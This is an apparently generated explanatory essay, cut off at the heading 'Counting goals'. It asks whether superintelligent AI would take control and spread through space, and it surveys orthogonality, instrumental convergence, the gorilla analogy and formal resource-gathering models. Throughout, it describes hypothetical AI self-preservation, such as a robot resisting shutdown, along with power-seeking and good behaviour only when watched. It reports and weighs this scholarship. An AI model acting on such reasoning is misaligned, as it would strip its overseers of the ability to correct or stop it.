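# Would superintelligent machines take control from humans and spread through the universe?

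## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No company has announced one, but several are trying to build one. Researchers in computer science and philosophy disagree about whether such machines would take control of the future from humans, and whether they would tend to expand through space and last for a very long time, whatever their other goals. The second question arises from the first because the matter and energy that would help a machine hold power on Earth are far more plentiful in space.

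The worry usually starts from a comparison with other animals. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) says that humans outdid them after "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization". The survival of gorillas now depends largely on human decisions, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the prospect of humans ending up in that position "the gorilla problem". Whether the comparison applies to machines depends on what kind of thing the machines are and what they are trying to do.

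### Agents, goals and utility

An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues goals in the world by choosing actions it expects to achieve them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave much the same definition and added that it doesn't matter what the goal is or how the system is built, so a neural network and a theorem prover both qualify. The word "goal" does not have to imply feelings. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, uses it in a minimal sense, in which saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour.

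An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. In a shorter essay with the same title, Dung gives the example of money, which people want for what it buys. In this literature, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and most of the argument concerns power as an instrumental goal. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its designers or users intended.

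Much of the theory concerns an idealised agent, the expected-utility maximiser. It gives every possible outcome *o* a score *u(o)*, its utility, and for each available action *a* it computes

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

the sum over outcomes of each outcome's probability, given the action, times its score. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that its utility is simply the number of paperclips in existence. An action with a 90% chance of yielding 10 paperclips is worth 9, an action with a 20% chance of yielding 100 is worth 20, and the agent takes the gamble.

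Omohundro argues that a real machine would come to resemble an expected-utility maximiser because any other way of choosing leaves an agent open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere they like better. A theorem that began with John von Neumann in the 1940s generalises this example, showing that an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources for nothing. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, whereas a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could, in Omohundro's view, look for all of them. Bostrom (2012) is more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that an agent that does not expect to be offered bets that exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little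 by holding a few, and saves the effort of correcting them. The maximiser is therefore best treated as a limit that capable agents approach when doing so benefits them.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much they require. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers any intellect that far outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest", whether or not it is conscious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) requires AI to surpass humans substantially in all capacities, including economic and military ones. This definition assumes part of the conclusion, because it takes little further argument to show that a machine with greater military capacity than humans could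 win a conflict. Bostrom's narrower, intellectual definition is therefore the fairer one to reason from.

### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom stated it in 2012, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. An enormously intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Many people's first response to the idea of a machine that makes paperclips for ever is that a truly intelligent one would see this as pointless, but according to the thesis it need not. Bostrom allows some minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, would not stay intelligent for long.

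The thesis depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence", roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom illustrates how this skill differs from good sense with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational but could still plan superbly. The thesis is also only about what is possible, and Bostrom says it does not mean that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing would be easy. If anything, he expects it to be hard for goals worth having, since human values are probably harder to specify than a goal like counting digits of pi.

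Müller and Cannon make the main objection. The standard case for danger, as they reconstruct it, has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is plausible if it refers to general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. The second holds for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. If both premises refer to general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and a machine that exceeds humans in every respect should be able to do the same. If both refer to instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. A superhuman chess program, for example, has no information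 about anything beyond the chessboard, and it is hard to see how it would escape anyone's control.

Dung replies that the objection confuses an ability with a motive. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone, but if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no reason to adopt a better goal, since doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung also considers a subtler objection from the mathematician Olle Häggström. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is necessarily motivated to avoid it. If moral truths exist and a superintelligence would know them, it seems that it would have to act on them. According to Dung, this misreads the philosophers' view, which is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. On that view, a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed would not have made a sincere moral judgement,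 but it would be no less dangerous.

The reply is a good one for agents that have a single goal. Müller and Cannon themselves remark that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another, which fits Dung's view that an agent needs an existing motive to revise its goals. But a machine with competing goals would have such motives, and it might revise its goals a good deal. The argument doesn't settle whether this would make the machine kinder to humans.

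Another objection is that the combination is possible but unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that classical decision theory merely assumes that intelligence and values are separate, and that in living things the two developed together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, but engineers shape many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and they can choose nearly any score. Dung points to game-playing programs that learned to circle endlessly, collecting points instead of playing the game as its makers intended, but leaves open whether an arbitrary scoring rule could produce the much broader skills of a superintelligence. Even if it could not, values that develop together with intelligence need not be gentle, since an evolved organism's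 needs start with its own survival.

So the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what could exist. It removes one reason for confidence, the hope that intelligence automatically brings goodness, but it does not establish how likely any actual machine is to have bad goals.

### What "taking control" and "drive" can mean

People who say that machines would take control may mean any of three futures. In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. In Bostrom's version, the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage and becomes a "singleton", an agent with no serious rival that can set policy for the whole planet. In gradual disempowerment, humans hand over work and decisions bit by bit until they no longer control their future, without anyone seizing power. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, describes this difference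 as one between losing control *of* machines and losing control *to* them. In a willing handover, humans decide that machines should inherit the world, and let them.

Assessing each of these futures requires different evidence. A sudden takeover requires machines that seek power, or at least pursue a goal that requires it. Gradual disempowerment requires only that relying on machines remains the convenient choice, so a test showing that an AI system has no hostile intentions would not rule it out. A willing handover is not strictly a takeover, because the humans who make the decision want it, though others may not.

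"Drive" is also ambiguous. It suggests an urge, like hunger, but *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses it to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the term because it sounds psychological, and observes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return. People file their taxes because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. On this second reading, a machine might protect itself or gather resources only because doing so helps it achieve its goals. The two readings lead to different predictions. An urge has to come from the machine's design or training, and may persist when it serves no purpose. To pursue something as a means, an agent needs only a goal and the ability to plan, and it would drop the means once it stopped being useful. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the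 claim that agents with very different final goals would share some of these means.

### From Butler to Bostrom

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the young English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines were evolving under human care much faster than animals or plants, and that humans were creating their own successors. Man would eventually become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them, but he allowed that they might one day reproduce without help. He described a gradual loss of control, in which more people each day spend their lives tending machines, and reasoned that if destroying every machine was already impossible, the servitude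 had begun. Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, records that the piece went into Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), and that Darwin took offence.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, reached a similar conclusion in 1951 on different grounds. He thought that machines able to learn would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to take control (reproduced in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Turing's former wartime colleague I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion"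 would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He nevertheless opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000, but none was.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. His speculation ends with the machines leaving the Earth and a civilisation "spreading outward from the sun, converting nonlife into mind" (quoted in Leithauser, *No Loyalty to DNA*, 1989). Moravec welcomed this. His later book *Robot* (1999) presents intelligent machines as children whom their parents will want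 to see outdo them, which makes him the clearest early advocate of willingly handing control to machines.

These passages give little reason why a machine would *want* control. Omohundro tried to give one in a 2008 paper, and in the accompanying talk he used the deliberately harmless example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so by its own scoring it should resist being switched off. More computers would improve its play, so it should try to acquire them, with no particular concern for their owners. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom combined this reasoning with the orthogonality thesis and applied it to space. He argued that a singleton with almost any final goal would have reason to send out self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the materials they find. His 2014 book brought the whole case to a wide public. In it, he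 also complained that the founders of AI research had expected machines to match humans but mostly never asked what would happen soon afterward.

### What AI systems can do in December 2026

AI systems now sometimes outperform top human experts at the experts' own tasks, which they could not do when Aguirre wrote in September 2024. They can also manage longer tasks. In 2024, according to a study by the research organisation METR that Aguirre cites, AI systems matched educated people on well-defined online tasks of up to about half an hour. The strongest models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities are still uneven, above the human level in some fields and below it in others, as MIRI expects of weaker AI systems. These systems still fall short of superintelligence as defined above, but they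 have weakened one half of Müller and Cannon's objection, because a chess program that knows nothing beyond its board is no longer a fair picture of what a goal-directed machine can be.

### The claims that the argument needs

The full argument, from clever machines to a transformed universe, rests on four claims.

1. Capability: people will build AI systems that are far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task.
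2. Motive: some of those systems will act as agents whose goals give them reason to take power from humans.
3. Success: having tried, they will manage it, despite human resistance and perhaps that of other AI systems.
4. Expansion: whatever they finally want, they will spread through space and try to last.

MIRI's chain of argument covers roughly the first three. MIRI splits motive into two claims, first that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and then that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones. Separating the claims is useful because either could be wrong on its own. A machine might pursue nothing in particular, or it might pursue what its makers intended.

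The probability of a takeover by this route is the probability of capability, times that of motive given capability, times that of success given both. Someone who put each of these first three claims at 80% would arrive at about 51%, so a person can find every step likely and still think the outcome is close to a coin toss. The probability of expansion is a sum over several routes. Machines might spread just as far without a takeover if humans gave them control willingly, as Moravec hoped, or if they obediently worked for humans who wanted to expand into space. A takeover might also not lead to expansion. Expansion could therefore be more or less likely than a takeover.

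## Why do humans dominate other animals, and does the comparison hold for machines?

The comparison with animals depends on the claims that humans control the fate of other species and that they do so because they are more intelligent. Biologists can measure this control by weighing and counting animals. Its cause is harder to establish but matters more for the comparison, because a machine could have only some of the advantages that made humans dominant.

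### How far human dominance goes

Humans make up very little of the biomass on Earth, but far more of it than wild mammals do. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the carbon in every major group of organisms. Of about 550 billion tonnes, plants hold about 450 billion and humans 0.06 billion, roughly as much as termites. All wild mammals together, from mice to whales, hold 0.007 billion tonnes, so humans outweigh them by almost nine to one. Livestock, mostly cattle and pigs, outweigh wild mammals by about fourteen to one.

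The total mass of wild mammals is about a sixth of what it was before humans began to reduce it. But the mass of all mammals has grown about fourfold, because people keep so many cattle and pigs. Besides killing animals, humans therefore largely decide which ones exist.

Milo's laboratory later traced the change since 1850, this time using ordinary weight. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while humans and their domesticated animals rose from about 200 million to 1.1 billion. The wild share of all mammal weight dropped from half to about 5%. Most of the loss was at sea, where whalers and other hunters reduced marine mammals from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million. In a companion study, Milo and colleagues (2025) multiplied the mass of each group of animals by the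 distance it travels in a year. By this measure, humans move about 40 times as much as all wild birds, land mammals and land arthropods combined. Sea animals still move more than humans, though fishing and whaling have halved their total since 1850.

These figures are rough, especially for the distant past. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes popular accounts for ignoring how uncertain the pre-human numbers are. Present numbers are also disputed. One group of critics used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for 158 species of wild land mammals, while Milo's laboratory estimates roughly 20 million tonnes for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, reject the higher figure as unreasonable. Even if it were right, humans and livestock would still outweigh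 wild mammals by more than ten to one.

Humans may also have wiped out many of the largest animals long before they had farms or cities. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. The losses of the last 50,000 years were moderate in tropical Africa and Asia and nearly total in Australasia, and they spared most small animals and plants. Svenning and colleagues find strong support for humans as the cause and little for climate. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to reconstruct their past numbers. About 91% had declined, and the timing fitted the worldwide spread of humans better than changes in climate.

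However, *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, describes scientific opinion as deeply divided, partly along disciplinary lines. Ecologists, such as Svenning's group, tend to blame humans, while archaeologists and palaeobiologists more often regard the question as open. The comparison with machines does not depend on resolving this debate, because the losses since 1850 are recent enough to leave little doubt that humans caused them.

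### Was it intelligence?

For most of the roughly 300,000 years since our species appeared, it was one large mammal among many. *Circling the drain* estimates that there were only about four million people when farming began some 11,000 years ago. They made up a tiny fraction of the weight of all vertebrates. The population has since grown two-thousandfold, mostly in the last two centuries. Human brains had reached roughly their present size long before farming, so a large brain was evidently not enough by itself to make humans dominant. Nobody can rule out later genetic changes in how those brains work, but genes change too slowly to explain much of such a rapid rise.

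Experiments on apes and children suggest that social skills were also needed. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying someone's solution to a problem or using a pointing gesture to find food. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time, and both kinds of ape about half as often.

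According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes. Their alternative, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills give them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge.

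The study has limits. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks. We can also learn little from toddlers about adults, whose physical reasoning goes far beyond a chimpanzee's, though teaching may account for much of that difference. And the tests may miss important differences between species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes despite having much smaller brains. The original study is therefore better evidence of where the human advantage begins, in early childhood, than of how large it eventually becomes.

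In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans thrive because of culture. In his account, each generation copies the skills of the one before and adds a few improvements, so people come to rely on techniques that none of them could have invented alone. His evidence includes stories of explorers who lacked local knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not follow the full local method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha but lacked their generations of experience in the area.

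Henrich also argues that larger communities can know more. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, the islanders' tools became simpler. He thinks this happened because a small, isolated population loses skills faster than it replaces them. Some archaeologists dispute this interpretation, but the general point does not depend on it. More people in contact with one another make more discoveries and have more chances to preserve them.

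Culture and individual intelligence can both help explain human dominance. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two closely related species in zoos, where their surroundings were alike. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. This fits the idea that animals with more opportunity to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn advanced human skills such as engineering. Most likely, human minds became good enough at learning, language and cooperation for knowledge to accumulate, and that knowledge then gave humans most of their power over other animals.

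Billions of humans, using techniques inherited from their ancestors, have a power over the future of gorillas that one unarmed, untaught human would not have. A machine that outperformed every individual expert would therefore not necessarily have similar power over humanity, because its rival would be a whole civilisation. The usual definition of superintelligence refers to the best individual humans, so a machine could meet it and still be less capable than humanity as a whole.

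### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Russell set out the gorilla problem, the prospect that humans will depend on machines as gorillas now depend on humans, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are stronger than humans, but this does not help them. As an argument for concern, the comparison needs three premises:

1. Humans control the future of gorillas because of their greater intelligence.
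2. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. No difference between the two cases would keep humans in control.

If all three hold, machines would come to control the future of humans. Given the evidence on culture, the claim about intelligence is true only if "intelligence" includes the ability to learn from others and build on what they know. Most of the disagreement concerns the claim that no difference between the cases would help humans keep control. One difference is that humans can design the machines, whereas gorillas had no chance to design humans. Russell himself does not accept the claim. The You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell* summarises his proposed remedy as building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are.

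The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, developed the same thought into what he calls the "second species" argument. Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems became better than humans at this and did not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. In Ngo's detailed version, there is a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it:

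1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, so that they aim at outcomes that humans do not want.
4. The development of such systems will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

This version has the merit of making the machines' goals explicit. The comparison with gorillas could leave goals unstated because everyone knows that humans want things. In the conclusion to his report, Ngo ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent systems, followed by the premises that misaligned agents would gain control, that the systems' goals would be misaligned, and finally that the systems would be agents with large-scale goals at all. He points out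 that intelligence was not the only cause of human success, because humans also had a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". He acknowledges that his arguments about machines' goals may rely too heavily on human psychology.

### Does a machine need an urge to dominate?

A well-known objection is that humans want power because evolution made them want it, and machines did not evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage reproduced in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complains that people who fear a takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

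The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this objection most fully in 2019, in *Scientific American*'s *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or claws, that can help an animal win dominance but does not make it want to dominate. People confuse the two because humans are a violent primate species in which intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and have offspring. Had we descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for mates. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, although competing males sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun conclude that the wish to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that even among humans, those who seek power are rarely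 the cleverest.

They are right that intelligence does not bring its own motives, as the orthogonality thesis also implies. But their examples concern rank within a species, such as which male gets to mate, while the gorilla problem concerns relations between species. Humans reduced gorilla numbers because they wanted farmland, timber, minerals and meat, not because they wanted to outrank gorillas. Whalers, who caused much of the largest recent loss of wild mammals, wanted oil and meat. These cases show that one species can take control of another's future without any urge to dominate it.

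Zador and LeCun argue that because machines have no evolved instinct for power or survival, their intelligence can serve whatever goals humans set. That would be reassuring only if humans could reliably set safe goals. The usual reply is that a machine without such an instinct may still want power or survival as a means to its goal, like Omohundro's chess-playing robot. Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

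The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who shares some of Zador and LeCun's doubts, is not convinced by this reply because he thinks it depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that a machine could be intelligent yet have no lasting goals of its own, and so have no reason to seek power as a means to them. This is a fair challenge, and the animal comparison cannot answer it, since every animal has needs. The formal arguments about agents address whether power would help with most goals.

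The remark that the cleverest humans do not rule concerns a different part of the argument, whether a machine that wanted control could get it. People differ much less in cleverness than species do, and allies, wealth and position easily outweigh the differences between people. This is a good reason to doubt that a slightly superhuman machine would quickly take charge. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence would, because a superintelligence would by definition also be better than humans at the political skills that bring people to power. If it could copy itself, it also would not have to recruit all its allies from among humans.

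### Could machines evolve the urge after all?

Even if intelligence does not produce a wish to dominate, competition between machines might. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in survival or reproduction that depend on inherited traits. It works in computers as well as in living things. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems already meet these conditions, because models differ, each generation builds on the last, and the market removes the less successful ones. He expects competing companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to the most effective systems, which he thinks will tend to deceive people and seek power.

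Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, agrees that AI systems evolve in this broad sense but denies that they must become selfish. Dogs evolved under the same three conditions, yet most are friendly because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. So far, humans decide which AI systems to develop and release, and their customers want systems that are helpful and safe. Fierce competition need not make products dangerous either. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Boudry and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Friederich, do accept that if superintelligent machines ever reproduced and competed without human supervision, selection could give them the urge that Zador and LeCun say they lack.

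*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, describes two ways AI could evolve. Humans could choose the selection criteria and control reproduction (the "breeder" scenario), or selection could arise in an open environment that nobody controls (the "ecosystem" scenario). The three researchers think that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence, just as many pests and viruses are dangerous without any intelligence. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it could pass on what it had learned, which organisms usually can't, and redesign itself instead of waiting for useful mutations. They therefore recommend that humans keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

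Boudry notes that domesticated animals keep some traits of their wild ancestors, which is why dogs occasionally bite and cattle struggle at slaughter. Machines have no wild ancestors, so the comparison with dogs is encouraging in this respect. It is less encouraging that a developer who rewards an AI system for good behaviour selects for what the developer can see, as animal breeders do. Boudry quotes Charles Darwin's observation that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". This hardly matters with dogs, because they are bad at pretending, but a system more intelligent than its developer might behave well only when someone was watching.

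### Other differences between machines and a rival species

Breeding dogs is also a case of the more intelligent party shaping the less intelligent one. If humans built machines far more intelligent than themselves, the less intelligent party would be shaping the more intelligent one, and history offers few examples of that. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this with a thought experiment in which ants somehow created humans who share the ants' interests. In one of several imagined memoirs, such a human spears an anteater, putting this ahead of personal safety. Conitzer asks which version of an ant-aligned human the ants could count as a success, and finds no fully satisfactory answer. The thought experiment probably makes the task look harder than it is, because humans, unlike ants, can explain what they want and correct mistakes. Still, the largest difference between humans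 and gorillas is that humans can design their successors, and this weakens the argument only to the extent that the designers know what they are doing.

Machines also learn from humans, while humans learned next to nothing from gorillas. Today's leading AI systems train on enormous amounts of human writing. A machine that absorbs human moral thought can at least learn what people care about. A forum post called *Are We Their Chimps?* predicts that a capable system would identify with humans as its forerunners, somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees. The comparison is not comforting, since chimpanzees are endangered despite human sympathy for them. Human writing is also full of ambition, rivalry and fear of death, so a machine could pick up traces of evolved motives without having evolved.

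If culture explains most of human dominance, learning from humans also has a consequence that strengthens the argument. Early humans had to accumulate their knowledge over hundreds of thousands of years. A machine can begin with much of it, so it would not be in the position of Burke and Wills, who were intelligent but cut off from what others knew. Ngo also expects AI systems to copy themselves and learn from one another. A skill that one system acquired could then pass to all the others at once, without the years of teaching that each new human needs.

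Machines depend on people, at least at first, for most of their electricity, chips, buildings and repairs. A machine that harmed the people who maintain it would soon stop working. This gives humans a protection that gorillas lack, because humans never depended on gorillas. How long it lasts depends on how much of this work machines learn to do. It may also protect humans less than it seems to. People relied on horses for thousands of years to pull ploughs and carry armies, but people still controlled the horses, and the number of horses fell once engines could do the work.

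Unlike gorillas, humans can also anticipate a threat to their dominance and try to prevent it. People have published worries about mechanical successors since at least 1863, and they can test machines, limit what the machines control, or decide not to build them. This seriously weakens any claim that takeover is inevitable. It weakens a conditional claim such as Ngo's less, because that claim already assumes that people make no concerted effort to prevent a takeover.

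### How much can an analogy establish?

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the second species argument. Its premise is that advanced AI systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary". He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. That seems reasonable, because the history of humans and other animals shows that a species without great strength or sharp teeth can come to decide the future of species that have both. It also shows that this can happen without hatred, when one side uses its greater knowledge to pursue its own ends and the other is in the way.

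The human case cannot show how likely machines are to take control, partly because it is the only example of an intelligent species dominating the planet. Chimpanzees, elephants and ravens are all intelligent by animal standards, and none of them dominates it. Humans themselves did not for most of their existence, so someone looking at the Earth 100,000 years ago would have had little evidence that intelligence leads to dominance.

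There are also too many analogies to choose from. Machines may resemble a rival species, or equally dogs bred to be friendly. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has compared humans and AI to a child and its mother. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, asks whether humans and AI might merge into a single evolutionary individual, much as simpler cells once combined to form complex ones. Each comparison fits some of the facts and suggests a different future. Choosing between them requires knowing what machines will want and who will control them, which is what we hoped to learn from the analogy.

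Ngo argues that the risk still deserves attention, using another comparison from Russell. Suppose we received a message from space that aliens would land within a century. People might doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, and still think it wise to prepare. Ngo warns against taking this argument too far, because if the probability of catastrophe were well below 1%, something would probably be wrong with the arguments for worrying about it. The probability of a takeover depends on the machines themselves, and first on whether their goals would give them a reason to seek power.

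## Would an agent with almost any goal seek power?

A machine with no urge to dominate could still seek power as a means to its goal, as Omohundro's chess-playing robot does when it resists being shut down. If this reasoning applies to nearly every goal, giving a machine a harmless-sounding goal is no protection. Since about 2016, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to turn the reasoning into theorems. They have shown, in a fairly precise sense, that power is useful for most goals, but this falls far short of showing that a machine would take power from humans.

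### The thesis and its exceptions

In a 2008 paper, Omohundro disputed the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also expected them to protect their utility function from changes and to keep whatever measures their success from being corrupted. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips might stop making them if its counter were stuck at a trillion, so it has a reason to keep the counter accurate.

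In Bostrom's version, instrumental convergence means that some things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. An agent can want to survive without valuing its own existence, because if its goal extends into the future, it can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist. A software agent may not need to preserve any particular copy of itself, because another copy with the same goal could pursue it equally well.

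Even an agent with a modest goal may seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32, so it might keep gathering resources to check the count more thoroughly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but an expected-utility maximiser would keep checking as long as this didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about.

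Bostrom also describes cases in which the usual means are not worth having. The larva of a sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from becoming cleverer, and one with equally powerful rivals may find that extra resources are not worth pursuing. The thesis also implies that good behaviour could be temporary. A machine that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with humans while this produced the most digits, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

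Omohundro and Bostrom rarely used the word "power". The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that it covers most of what they listed, since survival, resources, knowledge and intelligence all increase what an agent can bring about. Most of the later mathematics is therefore about power in general.

### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

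*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model that divides the universe into regions. An agent can act in each region, and some actions use up resources while others produce them. The agent can use resources gained in one region to act in another. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total.

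Suppose that the agent does not care what happens in one of the regions, can gather resources there without any lasting loss, and could use them to do better elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then involves gathering resources in that region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

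They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit but yields one unit of energy, enough to change a 0 to a 1 somewhere else. The agent burns nearly every bit in regions it is indifferent to. In regions it values, it turns bits into 1s and burns most of the rest. If humans lived in either kind of region and preferred some other pattern of bits, they would probably lose that pattern.

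Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that, even with plentiful resources elsewhere, an agent that wants more would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. They are replying to the physicist Frank Tipler, who has suggested that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. In the model, the agent also trades only as long as trade brings in more than force would. This weakens the hope that machines would trade with humans because trade is useful for most goals.

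These conclusions follow quite directly from the assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult. Their agent is close to omniscient and can foresee the result of each strategy, so it can calculate in advance how much human resistance would set it back. The model is most useful for showing what someone must assume to expect a powerful maximiser to leave humans alone. Either the agent cares enough about what happens to them, or it would lose more than it gained by taking their resources.

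### Counting goals

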